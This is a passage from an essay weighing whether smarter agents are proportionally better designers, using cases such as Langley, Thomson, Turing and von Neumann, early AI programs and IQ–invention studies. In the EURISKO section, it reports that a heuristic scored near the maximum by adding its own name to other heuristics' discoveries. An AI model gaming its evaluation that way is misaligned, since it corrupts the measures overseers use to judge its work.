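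Of these four cases, Langley's failure best supports Thorstad. Langley had a long scientific career, a capable staff, generous funds and 17 years of work on flight, so his circumstances were more than reasonable. His machine failed because its design was bad. But he was capable of good design, since his models flew and his team's engine was far better than the Wrights'. He misjudged which problems the models had left unsolved. It would also be rash to assume that he was more intelligent than the Wrights, who reasoned about lift, control and propellers as carefully as anyone of their time.

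### Thomson and Whitehouse on the Atlantic cable

Sometimes the great theorist is also the better engineer. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, became a professor at Glasgow at 22 and was one of the first two people to state the second law of thermodynamics. His contemporaries invariably ranked him at the top of British physics (Hunt 2004, *Lord Cable*). In the 1850s he argued with Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, about whether a telegraph cable under the Atlantic could cover its costs.

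Sharp signals sent into a long undersea cable came out late and blurred. Michael Faraday traced the trouble to the cable's ability to store charge, its capacitance. Thomson showed in 1854 that a pulse of current spreads along a cable much as heat spreads along an iron rod, and that the delay is proportional to the total resistance times the total capacitance. For a cable of length *L*, with resistance *r* and capacitance *c* per mile, this gives

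$$\text{delay} \propto (rL)(cL) = rcL^2$$

The planned cable was about six times as long as an existing line under the Black Sea, so the delay would be 36 times as long. Thomson warned that the cable would have to be six times as thick to make up for this, with 36 times as much copper and insulation per mile.

Whitehouse called this "law of squares" a fiction of the schools. Hunt (2020), in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, reports that Whitehouse measured delays of 0.08 seconds for 83 miles of wire, 0.79 for 498 miles and 1.42 for 1,020. The law predicts a 36-fold increase from 83 to 498 miles, but he found a tenfold one. From 498 to 1,020 miles it predicts a factor of 4.2, but he found 1.8. He also sent current through three wires at once, reported that this increased the delay, and concluded that a thicker conductor would not help.

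Thomson replied that the observed delay depends on how the signal enters the cable and how sensitive the receiver is, so the simple law did not apply directly to Whitehouse's tests. Using three wires was also the wrong experiment, because three separately insulated wires have a third of the resistance of one wire but three times the capacitance, so the product of the two, and therefore the delay, does not change. In a single cable with everything twice as thick, the resistance falls to a quarter while the capacitance stays the same, so the delay falls to a quarter. Whitehouse had measured carefully, but without the theory he could not tell what his measurements showed. Faraday, the leading electrical authority of the day, made the same mistake in public in January 1857 when he said that a larger wire would cause more delay.

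Thomson was also wrong about some things. He had blamed the Black Sea line's speed of about five words a minute on its length, but later calculated that it could carry about 100 words a minute with better instruments. He conceded that a cable of ordinary thickness could be profitable. He was new to practical electrical measurement, and had to work out for himself a standard method of comparing resistances that Charles Wheatstone had described in 1843. In December 1856 he joined the board of the Atlantic Telegraph Company, where Whitehouse was in charge of the electrical work.

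Thomson then measured copper wire from different manufacturers and found that some conducted nearly twice as well as others. Almost everyone, including practical engineers, had assumed that all reasonably pure copper wire conducted about equally well. He persuaded the company to specify conductivity when it ordered more cable, which no contract had done before. He also tried to devise a code in which a single swing of a needle would stand for a whole letter. The code proved impractical, but the work led him to the mirror galvanometer, which detected very weak currents by the movement of a reflected spot of light.

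After the cable had broken several times, the company's ships completed it on 5 August 1858. Whitehouse's receivers barely worked, and according to Thomson the longest word that the Irish station ever received entirely on one was "be". On 10 August the operators there read their first words from Newfoundland on Thomson's galvanometer. Whitehouse meanwhile sent pulses of probably thousands of volts into the cable from induction coils five feet long. When signals weakened, he had no standard resistances with which to locate the fault. He guessed that it was in the harbour and had a section of cable there replaced. The company dismissed him on 17 August. Thomson and another engineer later used resistance measurements to place the fault hundreds of miles out to sea. The cable had stopped working by early September.

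The contrast was less clear than later retellings suggest. The Linda Hall Library repeats the standard story that Whitehouse's 2,000 volts destroyed the cable, but adds that he has recently attracted defenders, some of whom argue that poor manufacture, storage and handling had doomed it from the start. Hunt also spreads the blame beyond Whitehouse. Three businessmen, none of them a cable engineer, recommended the design after ten days. Whitehouse had preferred thicker insulation and asked for three months to test samples, to which the promoter Cyrus Field replied "Pooh, nonsense". Later, the insulation melted on miles of the cable as it lay in the sun at Greenwich. Thomson had supported Whitehouse for most of this time and had praised the instruments that later failed.

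Still, Thomson's approach succeeded when the company tried again. Using a thicker cable built to scientific specifications, the company completed two working lines across the Atlantic in 1866. By the mid-1870s Thomson could boast that all long-distance cable traffic passed through instruments he had invented. He used his theory to decide which tests were worth running and to interpret the results, and intelligence can help any designer in the same way.

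None of this shows that Thomson was a better engineer because he was more intelligent than Whitehouse. He also had better training in physics, a laboratory and students to help with the measurements. His advantage did not last, either. He never fully adopted James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and Oliver Heaviside, who had left school at 16, showed how to apply it to telegraph signals.

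### The limits of famous failures

Langley's Aerodrome is enough to show that a person can be outstanding at science or mathematics and still design a bad machine, whatever one thinks of Leibniz's windmills. Intellectual distinction therefore doesn't guarantee good design in every field a person takes up. But these cases don't provide the kind of cleverer colleague Thorstad needs, because that requires comparing two people, and no one knows how Langley's general intelligence compared with Wilbur Wright's. The first modern intelligence test appeared in 1905, a year before Langley died. Historians judge these people's intelligence by their achievements, which for Thomson or the Wrights include the machines at issue.

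We also cannot tell from these cases how often people have one ability without the other, because people remember the failures of the famous and forget most others. Suppose that 100 brilliant people and 1,000 ordinary people each try to build a new machine, and that 40 percent of the brilliant people succeed but only 10 percent of the others. Then 60 brilliant people and 900 ordinary people fail. If historians write about half of the brilliant people's failures but only one in 300 of the others, readers will know of 30 failures by brilliant people and three by ordinary people. Brilliant people will account for ten of every eleven recorded failures, even though they succeeded four times as often.

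Examples of success are also subject to selection bias. The Wrights are famous because they flew, while few people remember the other self-taught builders of the period whose machines never did. Counting only the Wrights makes formal science seem of little use in aviation, just as counting only Thomson makes theory seem like all that cable engineers needed.

Stories are also retold because they have a satisfying moral. For two centuries, popular accounts repeated Frederick's letter rather than Euler's own warnings, although the warnings were in the archives. A collection of such stories therefore overstates how often great theorists fail at practical work, and adding more from the same books would not correct the error. Estimating how often people have intelligence without design ability, or the reverse, requires a group whose intelligence was measured before they had designed anything, including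 those who never went on to design anything.

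## Who designed the first computers and the first AI programs

In Chalmers's example, Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad does not question this history, and a footnote in the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper restates the objection by saying that Turing's cleverer contemporaries "did not design the first computer". Turing did not design the first computer, and nobody else designed it alone. Between 1943 and 1951, groups in Britain and the United States built a series of machines that increasingly resembled the modern computer, which keeps its program in the same electronic memory as its data.

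| Machine | First worked | People most responsible | Program in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Early 1944 | Tommy Flowers | No |
| ENIAC | Late 1945 | J. Presper Eckert, John Mauchly | Not at first |
| Manchester Baby | June 1948 | Frederic Williams, Tom Kilburn; Max Newman's role is in dispute | Yes |
| EDSAC | May 1949 | Maurice Wilkes | Yes |
| Pilot ACE | May 1950 | Turing (design), then a team that finished it without him | Yes |
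| Princeton machine | Summer 1951 | John von Neumann, Julian Bigelow | Yes |

### Turing's universal machine and the ACE

In 1936 Turing published a paper on the limits of mathematical proof. It describes an imaginary machine in which a scanner moves along an endless tape, one square at a time. For each combination of the symbol on the square and the machine's internal state, a table specifies what the scanner writes, how it moves and which state the machine enters next. In one of Turing's examples, a four-line table makes the machine print 0 and 1 alternately forever. Turing then described a universal machine, which reads another machine's table from its own tape and imitates that machine. One fixed machine can therefore do any calculation that follows definite rules, given the right instructions.

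Copeland and Proudfoot treat this as the origin of the stored program in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*. Haigh disagrees in *Actually, Turing Didn't Invent the Computer* (2014). Babbage had already thought of a machine that would do different jobs when given different instructions, and Turing's imaginary machines lacked the numbered memory locations that real programs depend on. Several teams had also built automatic calculators without any influence from Turing. If Haigh is right, computers would probably have appeared at about the same time without the 1936 paper, and "a computer or nothing" greatly overstates how much difference Turing's ability made.

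Turing designed a real computer after the war. He joined the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) near London in October 1945, and by the end of the year he had written a report on the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, with circuit designs, sample programs and a cost estimate. He borrowed notation and some elementary circuits from a report von Neumann had written a few months earlier, but most of the design was original.

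The cleverest feature of Turing's ACE design reduced the time spent waiting for memory. The ACE was to store data as pulses of sound in five-foot tubes of mercury. Each tube held about 1,000 binary digits, and a pulse took about a millisecond to travel down it before the circuits sent it round again. The average wait for a particular number was therefore half a millisecond. Turing made each instruction name the location of the next one, so programmers could place instructions where they would emerge just in time. If carrying out an instruction takes a quarter of a millisecond, removing the half-millisecond wait makes the machine three times as fast. *Alan Turing’s Other Universal Machine*, in Communications of the ACM, attributes a gain of about that size to this idea alone.

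According to the same article, "Turing was a better mathematician than an engineer" and his cost estimate of £11,200 was wildly unrealistic. His superior, John Womersley, told the laboratory's director to expect £60,000 to £70,000. The ACE group had no engineers, and the Post Office research station, where Flowers worked, could spare only two. One of them, Allen Coombs, recalled that on every visit the NPL had replaced the previous week's idea with a new one. In 1947 the American engineer Harry Huskey began a small test version, which Turing tended to ignore. Turing left for Cambridge that autumn, and the director halted Huskey's work. A team of mathematicians and engineers later revived Huskey's plan, redesigned the electronics and got the Pilot ACE running in May 1950.

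Copeland and Proudfoot blame the NPL's managers for the delay, while The National Museum of Computing's *Turing's 'Giant Brain'* attributes it to the complexity of the design. Some evidence comes from the two Post Office engineers, who later worked on their own to build MOSAIC, a large computer with about 7,000 valves that followed a version of Turing's design. It ran its first program in 1952 or early 1953, so the design was workable, like Babbage's. But Turing's constant revisions made it harder for anyone to build, and his successors at the NPL made more progress because they attempted less.

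Wilkes, at Cambridge, chose a less ambitious design from the start. He based the EDSAC closely on von Neumann's report because he thought users would gain more from a conventional machine soon than from a novel one later. Turing complained that the plan relied on "much equipment rather than thought". The EDSAC was running a year before the Pilot ACE, but it used 3,000 valves, compared with the Pilot ACE's 800. The Pilot ACE was also five to ten times faster than other machines of its time.

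This comparison, unlike Chalmers's example, is between two capable designers whose machines both worked. If the speed figure holds for the EDSAC, Turing's approach delivered about 19 to 38 times as much speed per valve, but it arrived a year later and made programming much harder. How much better one designer's product is than another's therefore depends heavily on what is measured, even when the products are as similar as two early computers.

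### The engineers

Flowers, a Post Office engineer, had experimented with electronic valves before the war. He thought he might be the only person in Britain who realised that large numbers of them could do high-speed digital computing. In 1943 he and his team designed and built Colossus, a machine with about 2,400 valves, to help break a German cipher. Its operators changed its task by moving plugs and switches.

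Turing did not design Colossus. Haigh writes that people often assume he did because he did related work at the same secret site, Bletchley Park. The procedures that Colossus carried out did depend on Turing's discovery that adding neighbouring letters of a message together revealed otherwise hidden patterns. Newman, a Cambridge mathematician who led a codebreaking section there, showed Flowers Turing's 1936 paper during the construction, but Flowers did not follow it up. Turing had more to do with the Bombe, an earlier codebreaking machine. He worked out its logical design, and the engineer Harold Keen turned it into working hardware. Turing could evidently design a successful machine when he had a good engineer to build it.

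After the war Newman got a grant to build a computer at the University of Manchester, and he helped bring in Williams, a radar engineer. Williams had begun working on computer memory while "knowing absolutely nothing" about computers. He wanted to store binary digits as spots of electric charge on the screen of a cathode ray tube, the kind used in televisions. The charge soon faded, and reading a spot tended to destroy it. Groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Pennsylvania had tried similar schemes without success.

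In the autumn of 1946 Williams noticed that his electron beam left a mark on the screen that gave advance warning of where a gap in the stored pattern began, which he could use to restore the pattern. He and his assistant Kilburn then realised that they did not need the warning, because a machine can read each spot and immediately write it back. Turing had stated this principle in the ACE report a year before. The NPL sent Williams a copy at about the time of his discovery, so it may have helped him, but he and Kilburn built a memory of the kind that Turing had only described.

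Kilburn designed the Baby to test it. To save equipment, the machine's only arithmetical operation was subtraction, which is enough for addition as well:

$$x + y = x - (0 - y)$$

On 21 June 1948, the Manchester Baby became the first electronic computer to run a program from writable memory, using a program of 17 instructions.

The participants disagreed about who deserved the credit. Kilburn said in 1997 that Newman "contributed nothing to the first machine", and the University of Manchester's *A trailblazing history* (2025) credits Williams, Kilburn and their colleague Geoff Tootill. But Williams recalled that Newman and Turing "took us by the hand" and explained how computers work. Copeland and Proudfoot add that Kilburn attended Turing's lectures on the ACE in the winter of 1946–47 and sketched a machine much like the ACE in December 1947. He then dropped it for a design whose logic was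 almost identical to von Neumann's Princeton plan.

They think I. J. Good, who later wrote the paper on ultraintelligent machines, was one of the people who brought the Princeton ideas to Kilburn. In May 1947 Good gave Kilburn a list of 12 basic operations, simplified from von Neumann's. Kilburn kept five, one of them modified, and added an instruction to stop. *Contested histories* (2010) challenges accounts that focus on Newman's contribution, so the dispute continues. But Williams, who had little reason to exaggerate the mathematicians' role, said that Newman understood computers but was not "the right sort of person to build a computer", while the engineers could build one once somebody had explained what it should do.

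### Von Neumann as the cleverer colleague

Von Neumann is the obvious candidate for Turing's cleverer colleague. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who knew both von Neumann and Einstein, said that von Neumann had the quickest mind he had met, but that Einstein's understanding was deeper. Von Neumann and Turing never took the same intelligence test, but many people would rank von Neumann first. If he was also a much worse designer than Turing, Thorstad would have a real example.

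In 1944 von Neumann joined the group at the University of Pennsylvania that was building ENIAC under Eckert and Mauchly. ENIAC had almost 18,000 valves, and its users had to re-route cables to give it a new task. In the spring of 1945 von Neumann wrote the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, about ENIAC's planned successor. The report describes a binary electronic computer with separate units for arithmetic, control and memory, and with short coded instructions stored alongside the data in numbered memory locations. Machines built to this design were smaller, cheaper and more reliable than ENIAC, and almost all later computers have used it.

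Von Neumann knew Turing's 1936 paper but may not have needed it to design a computer. Haigh and Mark Priestley presented three lectures that von Neumann wrote in 1945 in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM. In the lectures, he calls the universal machine "simple and neat", but adds that the analogy with a real computer breaks down because nobody can wait forever for an answer. Copeland and Proudfoot rely instead on later statements, including the physicist Stanley Frankel's recollection that von Neumann credited Turing with the fundamental conception. The lectures are better evidence about the design because von Neumann wrote them while working on it.

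Von Neumann may owe more to Eckert and Mauchly. The report summarised the group's discussions, but when his colleague Herman Goldstine had it typed and sent out, the title page named only von Neumann. Some historians think he only wrote up the engineers' ideas. Eckert had proposed the mercury memory, and a circuit for addition in von Neumann's lectures closely resembles one that Eckert and Mauchly were patenting. Arthur Burks, another member of the group, thought von Neumann's part was crucial because he set aside the details of the electronics and produced the first coherent plan of the whole machine. Haigh and Priestley consider the surviving evidence inconclusive.

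Von Neumann also depended on engineers to turn plans into machines. Huskey, who drew up the first detailed hardware designs for the EDVAC, said the report did not help him with them. In 1946, von Neumann started another computer at Princeton, with Bigelow as chief engineer. They planned to use a new type of memory tube, but it was still far from working in 1948. Bigelow then travelled to Manchester to see Williams's memory. The finished machine used 40 of Williams's tubes and became the most influential of the early American computers.

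So von Neumann was both clever and able to design. Even on a cautious estimate of his share of the credit, his work shaped later computers at least as much as Turing's did. If he was more intelligent than Turing, the two men fit the claim that smarter agents are better designers, but one pair is very little evidence for it.

Turing may be a better example of the cleverer colleague when compared with Williams. Many people would call Turing the more intelligent of the two, and he had described the memory first, but Williams was far better at making one. Williams also had years of training in radar electronics, so it is again hard to separate capacity from training. The example does show how much it matters which designers are compared, since Turing can be the good designer in one comparison and the poor one in another.

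### The first attempts to design intelligence

The proportionality thesis is about designing intelligent systems, and none of these computers was intelligent. Turing tried to go further in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, which described networks of simple, randomly connected units. A trainer would organise them by enabling some connections and disabling others. This anticipated the neural networks behind modern AI, but Turing had no algorithm for training his networks, and the only computer that could have simulated them was the tiny Baby. The NPL's director called the report a "schoolboy's essay", and Turing never published it. In 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley at MIT, who did not know of Turing's work, ran the first computer simulations of neural networks and trained networks of up to 128 units to recognise simple patterns.

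Christopher Strachey wrote one of the first AI programs. In 1952 it played complete games of draughts on a Manchester computer, using rules of thumb to guide its search for moves. Arthur Samuel, in the United States, took over the essentials of Strachey's program and in 1955 gave his own version the ability to learn.

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought that ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. At the workshop in 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon demonstrated the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. One of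 its proofs was several lines shorter than the published one, but a journal rejected the paper about it.

Machines with broad intelligence took many more decades. The organisers were outstanding scientists, including Shannon, the founder of information theory, but they badly underestimated the problem. This is only weak evidence that they were poor designers of intelligent systems, because their computers were far too small for the methods that later worked.

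### EURISKO and Cyc

In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat at Stanford began EURISKO, a program that could revise its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. It stored heuristics in the same form as its other ideas, so it could alter one, test the new version and record how useful it was. Lenat applied it to a tournament of the game Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the computer with a mind of its own*, EURISKO won easily in 1981 with a fleet based on principles it had discovered with some help from Lenat. Most of its opponents had about 20 ships, each with one huge weapon. EURISKO's fleet was so different that the organisers changed the rules, but EURISKO won again the following year.

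It is unclear how much of this was designed by the machine. A commenter under *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* reports that Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit and EURISKO 40 percent. The program also had trouble judging its own improvements. Lenat found that one new heuristic had received almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

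Lenat and Brown (1983), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, gave a deeper reason why self-improvement was hard. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had rediscovered mathematical ideas by making small changes to short pieces of code. For example, a small change can turn a test of whether two lists are identical into a test of whether they have the same length, which leads to the idea of number. They explained that this succeeded because the programming language, Lisp, is so closely related to mathematics that small changes to the code often gave meaningful concepts. But small changes to the code for a heuristic almost always gave a useless one. EURISKO got round this with a new language for heuristics, which Lenat had to design.

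EURISKO still ran out of useful discoveries. It is an early example of a system whose skill at improving itself did not keep growing, so its gains shrank. EURISKO had little intelligence outside the areas Lenat prepared for it, so it is not a test of whether more intelligence brings more design capacity.

Lenat concluded that the program lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc to supply it. His staff wrote everyday facts by hand in a logical language, for example that dead people do not buy things. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of these facts, it would learn the rest largely by reading. In the mid-1980s he estimated that the work would take about 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay on the project's history puts the eventual total at about 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million statements. Cyc had some commercial uses but never began to learn by itself as Lenat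 had hoped.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that such projects fail for a general reason. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method that makes better use of computing power overtakes the program. Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game, as well as Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can keep using more computing power.

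Sutton's argument depends on computing power getting cheaper. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. Waiting seven years then gains more than a trick that makes a program ten times as efficient, and after 20 years the same money buys 1,024 times as much computing power. Researchers could in principle use both the trick and the extra power, but Sutton answers that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less able to use that power.

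The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in a post called "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that successful learning systems also contain a great deal of human ingenuity. The standard image-recognition networks of the time applied the same small filter at every position in a picture, because their designers knew that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. A layer that connects every pixel of a 100-by-100 picture to every pixel of an output the same size needs 100 million weights, while a single three-by-three filter needs nine. Brooks also thought that a fair comparison had to count everything a solution requires, including the work of the people who design the network and prepare its data.

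Brooks's example is a good reason to read Sutton as allowing that intelligence is useful in designing AI, because the filter is a clever idea that helps a network make better use of computing power. But Sutton's examples suggest that a more intelligent designer should work on better general methods rather than write down more of what it knows. They also suggest that even an excellent method may achieve little without enough computing power, as happened with Turing's networks in 1948. Since 2019 developers have largely followed Sutton's recommendation, training general-purpose language models with vastly more data and computing power, and those models now do part of the work of improving AI.

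## Intelligence tests and invention

Armies that conscript young men have tested the intelligence of whole generations of them before most had designed anything. Patent offices record part of what these men later invent. Economists can join the two sets of records to compare the chances of inventing something at different levels of intelligence, rather than starting with people who are already famous.

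### Conscripts who became inventors

In a 2017 study of Finland, the economists Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen found that men with higher scores on the army's intelligence test were more likely to become inventors. The difference remained when they compared brothers close in age, who share their parents and usually their schools. Scores also mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or a lawyer, which suggests that they reflect something more specific than the ability to enter a demanding profession.

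*Tapping into Talent* (Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, 2024), a later and larger Danish study, used the army test scores of about 500,000 men, most of whom took the test at 18. Hardly any men in the lowest percentile ever enrolled in a PhD, compared with about 0.5 percent at the median and 6 to 7 percent in the top percentile. Among Danes with a PhD, 9.8 percent had a patent, compared with 0.7 percent of college graduates. Among men with the same level of education, those with higher scores were also more likely to hold a patent.

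The curve for PhDs gets steeper towards the top, but plotting it by percentile exaggerates the bend. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 51st takes less than half an IQ point, while the top percentile includes everyone above about 135 and has an average of about 140. If the chance of enrolling grew by a steady 6.6 percent with every IQ point, it would be about 13 times as high at 140 as at 100, which is roughly what the Danish figures show. A steady rise can therefore explain the figures without a special ability appearing at the top, and the curve shows no sign of flattening.

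Universities select students partly by exams that resemble intelligence tests, so clever people get into the laboratories where patents originate, whether or not they are good designers. Comparing people with the same education removes that advantage. But some people earn a PhD because their intelligence makes them good at research, and for them the comparison also removes part of the effect it should measure. The real contribution of intelligence probably lies between the estimates with and without controlling for education.

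From 2002 the Danish government made universities expand their PhD programmes, and by 2012 the yearly intake had doubled to about 2,400. The average test score of new students fell. Akcigit and colleagues report that the larger groups produced more inventions in total but fewer per person. That drop would be expected if intelligence helps people invent, but also if supervisors had less time for each student.

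The same economists built a model of economic growth in which a researcher's output of ideas, *q*, depends on talent, *z*, and laboratory equipment, *a*:

$$q = \varphi\, z^{\eta}\, a^{1-\eta}$$

Here φ is a constant and η is a number between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, a researcher with twice the talent and the same equipment produces only 1.41 times as much. With twice the equipment as well, output doubles. Researchers in the model buy equipment in proportion to their talent, so their output of ideas rises in proportion too. This is an assumption and not a finding, but it is relevant to the proportionality thesis because proportionate gains in the model depend on more talented researchers also getting more equipment.

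### Children with the same scores and different lives

The correlation between test scores and patents is unlikely to exist only because children from rich families score higher and patent more. The evidence for this is the Finnish comparison of brothers and the correlation in Denmark between a father's income and his son's score, which was only 0.18. Family circumstances still have a large effect on who invents.

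Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked patents and tax records to the school records of 2.5 million children in New York City. Maths scores at age eight or nine strongly predicted who would later apply for or receive a patent. Adding English scores did not improve the prediction.

Among children in the city's schools, 1.93 per 1,000 from the richest fifth of families became inventors, compared with 0.52 per 1,000 of the rest. If the poorer children had matched the richer ones' maths scores, their rate would have risen to 0.96, closing just under a third of the gap. A high score raised a poorer child's chances much less than a richer child's, and among the top 5 percent of scorers, the richer children were still more than twice as likely to become inventors.

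Girls and boys had almost the same maths scores at that age, and the small difference accounted for 2.4 percent of the gap between them in patents. The rest is unlikely to be a difference in the capacity to design. Bell and colleagues found that children tend to invent what the adults around them invent. A child whose parent holds a patent in amplifiers is much more likely to patent an amplifier than an antenna, and it would be odd if people inherited a talent for one and not the other. They also estimate that moving a child from a place with few inventors, such as New Orleans, to one with many, such as Austin, raises the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37 percent.

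Later work by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues supports the same conclusion with a different method. People who grow up near a university are more likely to get a degree, for reasons that have little to do with their future children's talent. The economists used parents' distance from a university to isolate the effect of their education, and found that having more educated parents greatly raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor. This effect became much weaker after a Finnish school reform in the early 1970s.

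Many children who could have become inventors did something else, so patents understate what clever people can design, especially for girls and the poor. The link between intelligence and design capacity could therefore be stronger than the link between intelligence and patents.

Patents are also a flawed measure of invention because, as Bell and colleagues note, people leave many innovations unpatented and patent many trivial ones. The median inventor in their data had one application and one citation, while a few had so many citations that the standard deviation was 118. Counting who has a patent gives the designer of a slightly better bottle cap the same weight as the designer of a new kind of engine. Such a count can show that smarter people are more likely to design something, but not how much better their designs are, which is what the proportionality thesis is about.

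### Differences within the top 1 percent

If intelligence stopped mattering above some level, a machine past that level would not become a better designer by becoming more intelligent. Ordinary tests cannot show whether this happens in people, because the most able people all get close to full marks. Benbow (2009) points out that by the end of school, nearly all future engineers and scientists with PhDs have reached the ceiling of college entrance exams. Yet the top 1 percent covers more than a third of the range of ability, from an IQ of about 137 to over 200 on the scale she uses. If people with IQs of 145 and 165 get the same mark, a graph of patents against marks cannot show any difference between them.

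The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, avoids a ceiling on scores by giving the SAT, an exam for 17-year-olds, to children of 12 or 13. It has followed more than 5,000 people for decades. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park et al., 2008) examined 1,586 of them, all from the top 1 percent, and grouped them by highest degree. In each group, people with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication more than 25 years later. Since everyone in a group had the same level of degree, getting into graduate school cannot be the whole explanation. But the study counted a publication as much as a patent, so the result is about scientific work in general and only partly about design.

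Lubinski and Benbow (2021), who have run the study for much of its history, say that researchers need a test with a high enough ceiling, a large sample, many years of follow-up, and outcomes that are rare or not capped at a low level to find such differences. They write that under those conditions "the illusion of a threshold effect dissipates".

The type of ability matters too. In *Creativity and Technical Innovation*, Kell and colleagues (2013) studied 563 people from the top 0.5 percent who had also taken tests of spatial ability, such as imagining how an object looks when rotated. They used the test scores to predict who would have patents and who would publish in each of three groups of academic fields. The maths and verbal parts of the SAT together accounted for 10.8 percent of the variance among these outcomes, and spatial ability for another 7.6 percent. More than four-fifths remained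 unexplained, though tests taken at 13 can't be expected to settle what people will do at 45. The figures also measure how well the tests predict the kind of achievement, not the quality of the inventions.

*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviews other results from the same project, which suggest that people whose maths scores exceed their verbal scores tend towards science and invention, and those with the opposite pattern towards the humanities. Chalmers remarks that the thesis may cover only "increases of a certain sort". For human inventors, the right sort seems to be increases in mathematical and spatial ability, which psychologists can measure without looking at anyone's designs. A broad measure of intelligence will therefore predict design ability less well than one weighted towards these abilities.

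Wai and Brown cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.19 between ability and creative achievement in science. Much of the underlying research asked people to report their own achievements, which makes the result less accurate. Correlations also look small when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 of the cleverest tenth of a population become inventors, and 0.5 in 1,000 of everyone else. The top tenth are then ten times as likely to become inventors, but because inventors are rare in both groups, the correlation between being in the top tenth and being an inventor is only 0.04, which accounts for 0.2 percent of the variance.

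### Terman's rejected laureates

The best-known evidence for a threshold comes from a study that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in California in 1921. Terman chose about 1,500 children, most with IQs of around 140 or more, and followed them through life. Many had distinguished careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys he tested and turned down, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, later won the physics prize. According to Nautilus, Alvarez was about ten when he scored too low to enter the study. He won in 1968, after work on bubble chambers for detecting particles, and Shockley shared the 1956 prize for the transistor.

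Hundreds of children outscored Shockley on intelligence tests, and none of them is known for inventing a device as important as the transistor. They are better examples for Thorstad's purposes than Langley or Leibniz, because their test scores show that they were cleverer than a great designer of their own time. But as with Turing, most people who outscore an outstanding designer will be worse designers, even if intelligence helps a great deal.

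Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman*, argue that none of the children Terman selected won a Nobel Prize in science because the prize is so rare and his IQ cut-off was so high. To illustrate the effect of rarity with invented numbers, if one person in a million won the prize and each of Terman's 1,528 children were 100 times as likely to win as the average person, the expected number of laureates among them would be 0.15, and the chance of finding none would be 86 percent. The high cut-off further lowered the chance of including a future laureate because it excluded many children who were nearly as clever as those chosen, and there are always more people just below a high cut-off than above it.

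Shockley and Alvarez were also far from average. A single childhood test score can easily be off by five points, and Terman's test relied heavily on language, which may have put two future physicists at a disadvantage. Their success shows that a child doesn't need to score 140 on that test to do great work later, but two cases are too few to tell whether a higher score improves the odds.

Researchers have tested the threshold directly, usually by comparing IQ with scores on creativity tests. The psychologist J. P. Guilford popularized the idea but failed to find the effect himself, and Wai and Brown conclude that little consistent evidence supports it. Several of the studies that found a threshold had small samples, and they disagreed about where it was, while larger studies mostly found none. A weaker claim has more support: people with below-average ability in childhood rarely achieve much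 creatively later, but high ability does not guarantee creative achievement.

Swedish earnings data do show something like a plateau. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* describes research by Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues on men who had taken the army's test. The research found that ability stopped rising with income among the highest earners. But pay depends on much besides skill, and the research, like the example of Turing's colleagues, starts with successful people and examines how clever they are.

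The human evidence thus favours the claim that smarter agents tend to be better designers, with no sign that the advantage stops at some level of intelligence. We can infer much less from it about whether design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, because none of these studies compares the quality of designs by people of different intelligence.

### From chimpanzees to people

Yudkowsky warned Chollet that human brains are too alike to show what a very different mind could do. That warning also applies to these studies, since they all compare people with one another. A contributor to a discussion on the economics site Econlib (2013) observed that a brain with ten times as many neurons would be far outside the range of human variation, and that nobody has all the gene variants that raise intelligence. Someone who did would be much cleverer than anyone on record.

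In his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky looked for evidence across species. A human brain is a little over three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same general plan. Chimpanzees strip leaves off twigs to fish for termites, while people build spacecraft. If a threefold difference in brain size and some reorganisation account for this gap, a moderate increase in the resources behind intelligence can bring an enormous increase in design capacity.

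The brain uses about a fifth of a resting person's energy, and large heads make birth dangerous. Natural selection should therefore enlarge the brain only while the extra tissue does more to increase the number of surviving offspring than these drawbacks do to reduce it. Fossils show that our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. If the benefits of extra tissue had fallen quickly, this growth would have stopped early. Yudkowsky infers that the benefits held steady or even grew, probably because better brain organisation made each addition more useful.

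The inference is reasonable, but the benefits it concerns are more offspring, not more inventions. Larger brains might have led to more offspring by improving hunting, or by helping individuals compete with other large-brained members of their group. In the second case, brains could keep growing even if each increase did little to improve anyone's ability to make things.

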